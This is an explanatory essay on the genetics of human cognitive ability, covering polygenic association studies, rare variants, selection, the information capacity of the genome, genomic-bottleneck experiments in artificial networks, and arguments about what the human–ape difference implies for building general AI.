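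The largest studies use years of schooling instead of test scores, because many more people have reported it. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, compared their study of three million people with earlier ones:

| Year | People | Significant variants | Variance explained by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 126,559 | 4 | 2.6% |
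| 2016 | 405,072 | 162 | 6.9% |
| 2018 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
| 2022 | 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

The number of variants found tripled between the last two studies, but the variance in schooling they explain rose by less than a third, so most of the newly found variants have weaker effects. In the 2022 study, one copy of the median variant is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling, and the strongest variants each explain about 0.04 per cent of the variance.

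### Separating a person's genes from their family

Years of schooling depend on much besides a person's own abilities. Parents pass on their genes and also provide a home, which their own genes influence. People with slightly different ancestry may live in regions with different schools. Partners tend to resemble each other, which concentrates certain variants in the same families. The results of an association study combine all these influences with the direct effects of a person's genes.

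Comparing members of the same family removes most of this confounding, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA at random, regardless of the family's wealth or region. Okbay and colleagues used about 53,000 people with genotyped siblings and 3,500 with both parents genotyped. Within families, the effect of the schooling score fell to 56 per cent of its original size. The variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so only about 31 per cent of it came from direct effects. For the cognitive performance score, 82 per cent of the effect and 68 per cent of the variance explained remained.

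Malawsky, Koko and colleagues (2026), in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, found a similar pattern in the IQ scores of British children. They split the schooling score into a cognitive part and a part related to other things, such as personality and social position. After they adjusted for the parents' scores, only the cognitive part had a clear direct effect on IQ. *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries* (2026) found no systematic relation between the size of these effects and a country's school system, so it's still unclear what the family influences consist of.

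These corrections reduce the estimated effect of a typical variant on schooling, but thousands of variants still influence it, each with a small effect.

### Rare variants

Most association studies cover only common variants, those found in at least 1 per cent of gene copies. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, used whole genome sequences from 347,630 people in the UK Biobank, which include variants as rare as one copy in 10,000. They estimated that heritability, the share of the variance in a trait that genetic differences account for, was 33 per cent for fluid intelligence and 35 per cent for schooling. Comparing relatives in the same database gave estimates of about 41 per cent for both. Rare variants contributed about 43 per cent of the sequence-based figure for schooling, the largest share among the 34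 traits studied.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* notes that both sides in the dispute over heritability think the study settles it, but they disagree about how. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* emphasises that the estimates for schooling and fluid intelligence fell from 48 to 61 per cent to 32 to 34 per cent as the researchers adjusted for ancestry and geography, while the estimate for height hardly changed. Further adjustment might lower them again. The same post cites a study of about 80,000 sibling pairs that put the heritability of schooling at only 7.6 per cent, but with a standard error of 9.5 points, so it's compatible with anything from zero to about 26 per cent. The sequence-based figure for schooling is probably too high, but the sibling data are too imprecise to replace it.

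Rare variants that damage a protein can have much larger effects than common ones. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) studied 76,783 people in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* and found lower cognitive scores in carriers of damaging variants in genes that rarely tolerate the loss of a copy. In Malawsky and colleagues' UK Biobank data, damaging variants lowered fluid intelligence most in genes where selection against such variants is strongest. But each is so rare that together they explain only about 1 per cent of the variance in adult cognition. Among the children, damaging variants had the largest effects at young ages and among low scorers, whereas the polygenic score became more predictive with age, especially among high scorers.

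These results allow a rough estimate of how many variants contribute. The significant variants in the 2022 study together explain 7 to 9 per cent of the variance in schooling, or about 0.002 per cent each. All common variants together explain about 20 per cent, based on Wainschtein and colleagues' figures. If every contributing variant were as strong as the average discovered one, it would take about 10,000 to explain that 20 per cent. The undiscovered ones are probably weaker, so the true number is probably higher.

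### Why so many variants matter

One explanation for why so many variants affect cognitive ability is that genes in a cell are densely connected. Under the omnigenic model, which Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed in 2017, a change in almost any gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects the few genes that act on the trait directly. Thousands of genes are active in the developing brain, so thousands could each have a small effect on cognition.

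Selection also helps explain why so many variants affect a trait. In *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection*, O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues (2019) propose that relatively few genes are critical for most traits, but that selection keeps large-effect mutations in those genes rare. The remaining common variants have effects too weak for selection to remove them, and they are spread across thousands of less important places in the genome. O'Connor and colleagues call this flattening.

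To test the idea, they needed a measure of how evenly the heritability is spread, since a plain count gives a strong variant and a negligible one the same weight. Roughly, their effective number of variants is

Mₑ = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each *s* is one variant's share of the heritability. Suppose that 100 variants affect a trait, but four of them account for a sixth of the heritability each. Four times 1/36 is 1/9, and the other 96 add little to the sum, so the effective number is about nine. Across 33 traits, O'Connor and colleagues found that heritability was about four times more evenly spread among common variants than among variants at frequencies of 0.5 to 5 per cent. Selection has had less effect on the rarer group, so this is the direction that flattening predicts. Their evolutionary models suggest that without selection against harmful variants, complex traits would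 be orders of magnitude less polygenic. *Widespread signatures of natural selection across human complex traits*, a later analysis, also found signs that selection keeps variants with larger effects rare in a wide range of traits.

The microcephaly gene ASPM fits this account, because its loss shrinks the brain drastically but its common variants have no detectable effect on brain size. The thousands of variants that affect cognition today therefore mostly reflect which changes were weak enough to survive, and do not show that thousands of genes are equally important to cognition.

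### Why an association study cannot see fixed differences

A variant with frequency *p* that changes a trait by *a* per copy adds 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance. That contribution is zero when everyone carries the variant, however large *a* is. Humans have two legs because of their genes, but most of the variation in the number of legs comes from accidents and disease. Similarly, an association study could not detect a change that every human carries, even if that change had doubled the size of the cortex.

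A change with a large benefit remains a variant only briefly. In a population of N people, a mutation with advantage *s* takes roughly 2 ln(2N)/*s* generations to spread to everyone. With N at 10,000 and *s* at 1 per cent, this is about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years, which is less than 1 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees. If ten such changes had occurred at random times on the human line, the chance that one was still spreading today would be only about 8 per cent. The lack of large-effect common variants in living people is therefore expected on either view.

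Polygenic scores don't work across species either. Okbay and colleagues' score, built from people of European ancestry, lost 85 to 89 per cent of its accuracy in Americans of African ancestry, partly because its genetic markers are inherited with different nearby variants in different populations. Chimpanzees lack most of the variants in the score, so a score computed for a chimpanzee would be meaningless.

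### How far many small shifts can move a trait

Association studies do show that there is plenty of variation for selection to act on. Suppose that *n* variants affect a trait, each adding *a* per copy and each at frequency *p*. People have two copies of each stretch, so raising every frequency by Δ*p* raises the average by 2*na*Δ*p*. The standard deviation that these variants produce in the trait is *a*√(2*np*(1 − *p*)). Dividing the first by the second gives the shift in genetic standard deviations:

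Δ*p* × √(2*n* / (*p*(1 − *p*))).

For variants that start at 50 per cent, the results are these:

| Number of variants | Shift if each rises by 1 percentage point | Shift if each rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 | 8.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 | 28 |

The average shifts in proportion to the number of variants, but the spread grows only with the square root of that number, so the average of a highly polygenic trait can change a lot while the frequency of each variant hardly changes. If common variants explain 20 per cent of the variance in test scores, one genetic standard deviation is about 0.45 standard deviations of test scores. If ten thousand score-raising variants each went from 50 to 51 per cent frequency, the average score would then rise by about 1.3 test-score standard deviations, or 19 IQ points.

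Human brains have about three times the volume of chimpanzee brains. Suppose that brain volume in the ancestral population had a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and that each variant changed it by a fixed percentage. Tripling the volume would then take an increase of about 11 standard deviations. If common variants again explained 20 per cent of the variance, 10,000 variants would each have to rise in frequency by about 9 percentage points, which is a very slow change over 240,000 generations.

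The calculation shows only that this route is possible. It assumes that every variant keeps its effect as the brain triples in size, and that the variants can shift without causing harm elsewhere in the body. The second assumption is doubtful. Wainschtein and colleagues found that the SLC39A8 variant is associated with 14 traits, and *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation* (Koch and Sunyaev, 2021) reviews evidence that much of the selection on such variants comes from their effects on traits other than the one under study.

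Direct evidence of polygenic shifts in humans is also less secure than it once seemed. In 2013, *Signatures of natural selection on genetic variants affecting complex human traits* examined nearly 1,300 variants linked to 38 traits and concluded that selection on existing variation was common, with height among the clearest cases. In 2019, teams led by Jeremy Berg and Mashaal Sohail found that much of the evidence for selection on height in Europe came from small errors in adjusting for ancestry. Like the variants' real effects, these errors add up over thousands of variants when they point in the same direction.

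### How large adaptive steps should be

Theory gives some guidance on whether evolution tends to use large changes or small ones. In 1930, the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher pictured an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, at some distance *d* from the best possible combination. A mutation moves the point a distance *r* in a random direction, and it helps if the point ends up closer to the optimum. When there are many traits, the probability of this is about

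1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*d*),

where *n* is the number of traits and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits, a mutation that moves the organism by 2 per cent of the distance to the optimum has a 46 per cent chance of helping. At 20 per cent of the distance the chance is 16 per cent, and at 60 per cent it is about one in 750. A large mutation that improves one trait usually upsets too many others. Fisher concluded that adaptation consists of very small steps.

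Motoo Kimura later pointed out that Fisher had left out chance, which eliminates most slightly beneficial mutations, so mutations of intermediate size should contribute most. In 1998, H. Allen Orr modeled a population all the way to the optimum. Fairly large mutations can help while the population is far from the optimum, and the mutations that become fixed get smaller as it approaches. Over the whole process, the sizes of the fixed mutations follow a roughly exponential distribution, with a few large ones and many small ones.

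In an exponential distribution, the largest tenth of the steps contributes about a third of the total, but the share from the single largest step depends on how many steps there are. On average, it would be about 29 per cent with ten steps, 5 per cent with 100 and less than 1 per cent with 1,000. Orr's result predicts the shape of the distribution but not the number of steps. The 6 per cent enlargement from HARE5 in mice is about 5 per cent of the threefold difference in brain volume on a logarithmic scale. If a human fetus responds as a mouse does, the effect of HARE5 would be about the size expected for the largest of 100 steps.

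In Orr's model, the optimum is fixed and new mutations spread one at a time. Michael Kopp and Joachim Hermisson later modelled a moving optimum and found that slow movement favours smaller steps, because the population never falls far enough behind for a large mutation to help. The human brain grew over two or three million years, which suggests a moving optimum, although fossils are too sparse to rule out sudden jumps.

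### What crosses between breeds and species show

Biologists can test these predictions by crossing two breeds, or two species that can still interbreed. The second generation inherits a random mixture of the two genomes, so researchers can look for chromosome segments that are associated with the trait. In 1998, Toby Bradshaw and colleagues crossed two species of monkeyflower, one pollinated by bees and the other by hummingbirds. For nine of 12 flower traits, at least one segment explained a quarter or more of the variance. In 2010, Adam Boyko and colleagues compared dog breeds without crossing them and found that three or fewer regions of the genome explained most of the variation in body size and in many other physical traits.

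These results seem to favour a few large changes, but the method is biased towards finding them. In a cross with 100 offspring, a segment must appear to explain about 13 per cent of the variance to reach the usual significance threshold. A segment that really explains 2 per cent will pass only if chance exaggerates its effect, so reported effects look larger than they are. William Beavis showed with simulations in the 1990s that this inflation is severe with 100 offspring and nearly disappears with 1,000. A segment can also contain millions of DNA letters, and several small changes inside it will look like one large change.

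A larger experiment on maize gave a very different result. Plant breeders in Illinois had selected one line for high oil content in the kernels and another for low oil content for 70 generations. In 2004, Cathy Laurie and colleagues crossed the two lines and found about 50 regions of the genome that affected oil content. Most had small effects, and together they explained about half of the genetic variance. The rest presumably came from regions whose effects were too small to detect.

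Dog breeders worked with small populations and often chose to breed unusual animals, which favours mutations of large effect. The human brain grew over roughly 100,000 generations in a population that probably already had a lot of genetic variation, so its growth is more likely to have depended on many variants of small effect, as oil content in maize does. However, selection can also act on a rare duplication like the one that produced ARHGAP11B, and a trait can depend on both one such change and thousands of small ones.

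## How much information the genome holds about the brain

The genetic changes in the human line, whether a few large ones or thousands of small ones, modified a genome that could already build an ape's brain. We can compare the sizes of these changes, the whole genome and the brain's wiring by measuring all three in bits.

### How much the genome can hold

A DNA letter has four possible values, so it can hold at most two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, so it can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Each person has two copies, but they are so alike that the second adds little. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, a 2014 paper, points out that one person's genome takes only a few megabytes to store as a list of differences from a reference sequence.

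Much of the genome probably has no function. If selection conserves 5 to 10 per cent of it, the conserved part holds at most 39 to 78 megabytes, and the part that codes for proteins holds at most 8 to 16 megabytes. The true amounts are lower because many positions work equally well with more than one letter. Conservation is an imperfect guide to function, but however much functional information the genome holds, the brain shares it with the rest of the body.

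Others have tried to estimate the total from how much information selection can maintain. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of parents with 16 children, only two of whom reproduce. Selection keeps one child in eight, or three bits. The essay puts the typical figure for mammals at about one bit per generation. Selection must also offset the damage from mutation. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used this to derive a ceiling of 25 megabytes, or 100 million DNA letters, about the length in which one new mutation appears per generation. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* reports that a computer simulation contradicted his calculation, although the real total could still be below 25 megabytes.

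### Why the genome cannot list the brain's connections

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the genome's capacity with the length of a complete wiring list. The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with more than 1,000 synapses each. Specifying the target of one synapse means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. A list of 10¹⁴ connections therefore takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, 600,000 times what the genome can hold. For the cortex alone, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimated at least 10¹⁵ bits, which is at least 160,000 times the genome's capacity. Counts of neurons and synapses are rough, but no plausible error in them would close the gap.

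Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. A bigger genome would not remove it. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, could hold only about 1/15,000 of the human wiring list.

A genome can be large enough to list every connection in a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which takes 302², or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring, so their genome may well specify each connection.

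The calculation rules out a genome that specifies each connection in a mammal's brain individually, but the genome could still contain rules for making those connections. For example, the short rule that every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours describes a network of any size. Such a network would do little of interest, but real brains also contain repeated structures, such as the columns of the cortex.

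Zador argues that these rules must specify a lot of behaviour, because many animals can do complicated things before they have had time to learn them. A colt walks within hours of birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. He also suggests that the bottleneck may be useful, because a genome too small to store particular solutions has to store general ones, which are more likely to work in new situations.

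### Squeezing an artificial network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested these ideas on artificial neural networks, which are programs made of simple units joined by adjustable weights. A large network, the p-network, performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits, and a much smaller one, the g-network, generates the p-network's weights. Every unit in the p-network has a binary label, loosely like the molecular tags on a neuron's surface. The g-network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the p-network's weights.

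The two networks train alternately. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the task. The g-network then learns to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as its few parameters allow, and its output becomes the p-network's next starting weights. After 500 rounds on the image tasks, the team generated a p-network from the g-network alone and tested it without further training.

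| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |
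| BeamRider, a video game | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Near the trained level | – |
| Running with a simulated cheetah | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Near the trained level | – |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on either image task. Shuffling the generated weights for the digit task lowered the score to that level, so the network's ability depended on how the weights were arranged and not just on their overall range. A few hundred or a few thousand numbers can therefore encode most of what a far larger network learns in training.

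The compression factors are less impressive than they look, because the large networks were bigger than their tasks required. A model with no hidden layer recognises about 92 per cent of the digits with 7,850 parameters. The g-network that scored 94 per cent had 322 times fewer parameters than the large network, but only about four times fewer than this simple model. The factors are also far below the 160,000 that the cortex would need. In BeamRider, performance was maintained up to about 3,500-fold compression. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible g-network grows only with the logarithm of the number of units, so larger networks might allow much higher factors, but they did not test networks close to the size of a brain.

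### Does the bottleneck help with new tasks?

Zador's suggestion that a bottleneck favours general solutions got mixed support. The team used the g-network trained on digits to set the starting weights of a network that had to recognise pictures of clothing. That network learned slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits.

The results were better with a harder task. A network that started with weights the g-network had generated for colour photographs learned to read house numbers in street photographs as fast as one that started with all the original weights, although the g-network had 92 times fewer parameters. A network that started with only the generated first layer, the one closest to the image, reached 50 per cent correct in about 3.2 passes through the training data, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed version. Starting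 with only the last two layers made learning slower than starting with random weights. This makes sense if early layers detect edges and textures that occur in most images, while late layers are specific to the original categories.

In the cheetah task, uncompressed networks often earned the reward in odd ways, such as tumbling or sliding along on the animal's back, while compressed ones ran normally. When the team increased gravity by half, the compressed networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than uncompressed ones. However, compression did not speed up learning on the original photograph task. The compressed network started with a higher score and then improved at the same rate as any other network at that score.

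The algorithm does not model evolution or development. Each generation directly inherits what the previous one learned, which does not happen in biological inheritance. The algorithm also calculates which weight changes will reduce the error, whereas mutation is random. It has no equivalent of cell division or migration.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built on the same approach in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. They trained networks on two memory tasks, one of which was to report whether the number of 1s among the last *N* digits was odd or even. Their network grows by adding a copy of a module of 20 to 80 units each time *N* increases. With *M* units per module, the number of connections between modules grows as *N* × *M*², or about 240,000 for *N* = 40 and *M* = 80. A g-network with three layers of 16 units generated all of these connections,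 and its number of parameters hardly changed as *N* increased. For modules smaller than 60 units, the generated networks also withstood random changes to their weights better than directly trained ones.

Copying a module resembles how a larger cortex has more columns of the same kind, and here too more copies needed almost no extra information. But the g-network generated only the connections between modules. The team trained the connections inside the first module separately and then copied them, so the compression covers only part of the network.

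### What the genome does encode

Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, argue that the genome is neither a blueprint nor a program. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular fold of the cortex, as part of a blueprint would, and DNA does not list steps in order, as a program does. DNA directly specifies the sequence of RNA and protein molecules and how tightly different molecules bind to one another and to DNA. These binding strengths determine which genes are active in which cells, and so what each cell does next.

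Mitchell and Cheney compare this with an artificial neural network that compresses pictures of horses into a short list of numbers and then generates new pictures of horses from the list. The genome is like the list, and the developing embryo decompresses it. Each feature of a picture depends on many numbers, much as one trait depends on thousands of variants, and each number affects many features. Unlike the artificial network, an embryo has to build its own decoder as it grows, because every new type of cell uses the genome differently.

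For the brain, the inherited information includes at least the following:

- growth rules, such as how long progenitors keep doubling before they start to make neurons
- cell types, each defined by the genes it keeps active
- architecture, meaning the layers, the areas and the broad pattern of connections between them
- learning rules, which determine when a synapse strengthens, weakens or disappears

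A rough calculation shows how short such rules could be. Jorstad and colleagues found 57 cell types in one region of the human cortex. A table of the chance that each type connects to each other type has 57 × 57 entries and, at eight bits an entry, takes about three kilobytes. A similar table for the 360 areas of the human cortex takes about 130 kilobytes. But if every type had separate rules in every area, the table would have 421 million entries and fill more than half of the genome. Most wiring rules must therefore apply across many areas, with small local adjustments.

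The genome also doesn't have to encode information that a developmental process can get from elsewhere in the body or from the environment. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022) call this developmental compression in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, and use blood vessels as an example. The genome does not specify where each vessel goes, because vessels grow towards cells that signal a lack of oxygen. This may have mattered as the human brain expanded during evolution, since a larger cortex would attract more blood vessels without any new genetic instructions. Learning also supplies information that the genome leaves out. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the ability to make maps is innate, but the contents of each map depend on the place.

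### How short could the recipe for a brain be?

Several writers have concluded from the genome's low capacity that the brain's basic design is simple. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) argues that describing an untrained brain takes megabytes, while describing a trained one takes terabytes. In 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 megabytes once its repeats are removed, and assumed that half of this concerns the brain. He equated those 25 megabytes with about a million lines of code.

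The biologist PZ Myers objected that the genome is not a program whose length measures the complexity of the brain. A gene's effect depends on how its protein folds, what the protein interacts with in the cell, and which signals arrive from neighbouring cells. A programmer who had the whole DNA sequence but no cell to express it would know almost nothing about the brain.

The objection is correct about what the number means, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. DNA is written for a fertilised egg, so converting it into a computer program would require adding a description of the egg and its chemistry. The laws of that chemistry are short to write down, but simulating a growing brain from them would take far too much computing. A practical program would need explicit rules instead, and nobody knows how long those would be. Mitchell and Cheney list as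 an open question how much the physics of cells contributes to development.

There are also reasons to think the egg adds less than Myers implies. *A nonclassical symbolic theory* points out that the same cellular machinery builds organisms of very different complexity from different genomes, so the machinery cannot contain much that is specific to brains. Mitchell and Cheney note that the mother's genome encodes the egg's proteins, so the 775 megabytes already include instructions for much of the machinery that reads the genome.

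Kurzweil's figure could also be too high as an estimate of the learning algorithm alone. It includes instructions for how neurons feed themselves and repair damage, along with the circuits for breathing, hunger and fear. Most of this could be left out of a description of the rules by which the cortex learns. The size of the genome therefore sets a loose limit on what a parent passes on through DNA, but it does not measure the length of the learning algorithm.

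### The cost of the human changes in bits

The information in the changes on the human lineage is easier to measure, at about 33 bits per substitution. An efficient code for *k* changes saves log₂(*k*!) bits from the total, because the changes can be listed in *k*! orders and the order does not matter.

| Substitutions on the human line | Named one by one | Named as an unordered set |
|---|---|---|
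| 10 | 41 bytes | 39 bytes |
| 1,000 | 4.1 kilobytes | 3.1 kilobytes |
| 30,000 (the high estimate for protein changes) | 124 kilobytes | 74 kilobytes |
| 1 million | 4.1 megabytes | 1.8 megabytes |
| 15 million (all of them) | 62 megabytes | 20 megabytes |

The number of bits needed to write the changes down is separate from the amount of information selection added, which has its own limit. If selection can remove about a tenth of the population in each generation, as Haldane assumed, it can add log₂ 1.1, or 0.14 bits, per generation. Over 240,000 generations that comes to 33,000 bits, or about four kilobytes. One bit per generation would give 30 kilobytes, and three bits would give 90. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, calculates that the limit is typically a few bits per generation, and concludes that the human brain gained very little new design information in the past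 two million years compared with what the mammalian brain already contained.

This conclusion depends on the limit, which researchers still dispute. The post summary suggests that Worden's original 1995 calculation was either wrong or needed extra assumptions. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general bound. They also find that, for a given amount of variation in fitness, selection gains the most information when it acts weakly on each position, so many weakly selected changes add information more efficiently than a few strongly selected ones.

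### A short list of edits to a recipe of unknown length

The figures in the table measure how much information it takes to describe the human genome given the ape genome and an ape egg. They can be tiny even if the ape genome itself takes a lot of information to describe.

Changing the number of times a program repeats a step from 20 to 21 takes an edit of a few bytes, whether the program is one page long or a million. If one extra round of progenitor doubling produced most of the additional human neurons, the genetic change behind it could be about as small. We would learn nothing from its size about how much DNA it takes to make a progenitor, a neuron or a synapse that changes with experience.

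The effect of a genetic change also depends on the rest of the genome. ARHGAP11B had different effects in mice and ferrets, and it would not produce any part of a brain in a bacterium.

We can't infer from the number of bits needed to describe the genetic changes whether few or many of them mattered. Ten substitutions take 41 bytes and ten thousand take 41 kilobytes, which is still only about a thousandth of the lowest estimate for the conserved part of the genome. The number of bits also doesn't depend on the size of a substitution's effect, so a neutral substitution takes the same 33 bits as the one that gave ARHGAP11B its function.

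The short list of edits limits how much the descriptions of the two genomes can differ in length, because the human genome can be fully specified by the ape genome plus the edits. If the part of the ape genome that builds a brain takes 20 megabytes to describe, the human part also takes about 20 megabytes, and nearly all of it is older than the human line. This agrees with Zador's observation that there is no evidence of any fundamental neurobiological principle in the human brain that a mouse's brain lacks.

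## What few or many changes would imply about a key ingredient of general intelligence

If a few changes to an ape genome produced human cognition, one of them might have supplied the key ingredient of general intelligence, and AI developers might be able to find that ingredient too. Writers on AI start from roughly the same facts, that the human and chimpanzee genomes are similar and that the lineages split only six million years ago, but they reach very different conclusions about what the ingredient is.

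### Deutsch: one idea in the DNA difference

In his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that the human ability to create new explanations differs in kind from anything apes can do. Since apes lack this ability, he reasons, the information that produces it must be in the "relatively tiny number of differences" between human and ape DNA. He concludes that a single idea may be all that separates us from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

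The first premise, that apes completely lack general intelligence, is hard to check. David Deutsch argues that nobody can test for general intelligence as they would test software, because people are distinguished by choosing their own motivations (The Decoder, *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*). If no test can detect general intelligence, no test can show that apes completely lack it.

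*David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, raised two objections to the second premise. The first is that the mother may help shape the fetal brain by controlling which genes are active. But human and chimpanzee mothers differ largely because of their DNA, so most of that influence still comes from the difference between the genomes. The second, more serious objection is that some of the ability may come from culture.

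Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a DNA difference that is small compared with a genome can still hold several separate ideas. Even the four kilobytes that selection could have added under Haldane's strict limit would be enough.

A very short DNA change also need not contain a simple idea. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on one gene, *eyeless*, in parts of fruit-fly larvae that normally become legs, wings and antennae, and the adult flies had extra eyes there. Switching on one gene was enough because the fly genome already contained the instructions for building an eye, so a person who knew only about that gene could not build one. An extra round of progenitor doubling would likewise depend on instructions already in the ape genome.

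One participant in a LessWrong discussion supposed that intelligence requires four components, A, B, C and D, and that chimpanzees have the first three. Adding D to a chimpanzee would then produce a human, but adding D to a machine that lacked the other three would do nothing. Nobody had built a machine with a chimpanzee's abilities, so a small step from ape to human did not mean a small step from existing software to AGI.

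Another participant thought that AI lacked what apes have, rather than what separates us from them. Language models fit this view fairly well, since developers got machines to write fluent prose before they could build a robot as agile as a chimpanzee. Engineers therefore do not have to add the components in the order evolution did. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so their success does not show that a system could develop human abilities with neither the ape components nor human work to learn from.

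### Yudkowsky: better algorithms made larger brains worthwhile

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that human brains process information in better ways and don't just have more neurons. His main premise is that organ size can change quickly under strong selection. If enlarging an australopith's brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. Because it took millions of years, most of that time must have gone into improving the algorithms.

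He adds that better algorithms must have made larger brains more useful. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and large heads make birth dangerous, so selection enlarges the brain only while the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Human brains stopped growing at a much larger size than ape brains, which suggests that each extra bit of brain had become more useful.

The premise about speed is sound. Tripling brain volume meant a shift of about 11 standard deviations. Even weak selection that moved the average by a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation would have done this in about 1,100 generations, or less than 30,000 years. The actual growth took two or three million years, about a hundred times as long, so something must have held it back.

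Our ancestors' brains could have grown slowly without any improvement in their algorithms if meat, cooking or help with childcare gradually made large brains easier to feed and large-headed infants easier to raise. These changes would also explain why brains stopped growing at a larger size than before. Yudkowsky's argument shows that something limited brain size, but it doesn't identify what.

People with unusually small brains provide better evidence for his conclusion. In primary microcephaly, the brain can be about as small as a chimpanzee's, yet many affected people learn to speak, usually with some intellectual disability, while chimpanzees raised by humans do not. Something about the human brain besides its size must therefore help it acquire language, although a small human brain may have more neurons than its volume suggests.

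None of this evidence favours a single key ingredient. Yudkowsky sees no sign that each successive improvement in human ancestors' brains took evolution much longer than the last, which fits a series of improvements better than one breakthrough. The adult human cortex has the same main cell types as a chimpanzee's, so any algorithmic changes probably lie in the wiring, the timing of development or the rules by which synapses change. Candidates for such changes are the extended arcuate fasciculus and the slower maturation of synapses in humans.

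### The same design, enlarged and trained for longer

A contributor to Astral Codex Ten draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the same few million years were too short for evolution to invent a new kind of intelligence, so it mostly enlarged the chimpanzee brain. Slow, deliberate reasoning would then be a slightly different use of the fast, intuitive processing that apes already had. If so, AI developers may need only larger systems and more training, not a new ingredient.

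The length of the interval alone does not show whether the human brain was only enlarged or also redesigned. Yudkowsky considers the interval too long for enlargement alone, and the contributor considers it too short for a new design. But selection could have enlarged the brain much faster than it did, and four kilobytes of new information would be enough to specify a changed learning rule.

The scaled-up primate brain and the long human childhood both support the scaling reading, but these differences look too small to explain the gap in cognition. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment on a 2025 essay, guesses that making a human brain ten times larger would add about four standard deviations of IQ. At that rate, a threefold difference in size is worth about 1.9 standard deviations, or 29 IQ points. People who score 29 points below average still use grammatical language,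 and no chimpanzee does. Chimpanzees' shorter childhood would add to the predicted gap, and Greenblatt's guess may not hold for smaller brains, but the returns to size would have to be much higher than he supposes for scaling alone to explain the difference.

If having nearly five times as many cortical neurons as macaques gave chimpanzees no advantage on social tasks, it would be surprising if merely doubling the chimpanzee number gave humans language and science. For scaling to explain the difference, there would have to be a threshold that human ancestors crossed and chimpanzees did not.

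### A threshold for accumulating knowledge

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes such a threshold in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans dominate other species mainly because they inherit tools and knowledge that no individual could invent alone. Once human ancestors could copy one another well enough for improvements to accumulate, selection favoured brains that were better at learning from others, which let more knowledge accumulate. The genetic changes that started this process could have been small.

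Henrich had already modelled the threshold in 2004. In each generation of a group of N people, everyone tries to copy the most skilled member. The most likely copy falls short of the model by an amount α, and copies vary by an amount β, so a few learners do better than their model. The group's average skill then changes each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill accumulates only in a group of more than e^(α/β − 0.577) people. If the copying loss, α, is eight times β, the group needs about 1,700 people. Reducing α by a quarter, to six times β, lowers the number to about 230. A modest improvement in copying could therefore let an ordinary-sized population start accumulating skills that its ancestors kept losing.

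Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, where people stopped making bone tools and some other equipment after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Critics have questioned both the Tasmanian case and the wider link between population size and technology. The evidence on copying is stronger, because toddlers were far better than chimpanzees at social learning in Herrmann and colleagues' tests. Even so, the model does not explain what made copying better, which could have been one change in social motivation or many changes in attention, memory and speech.

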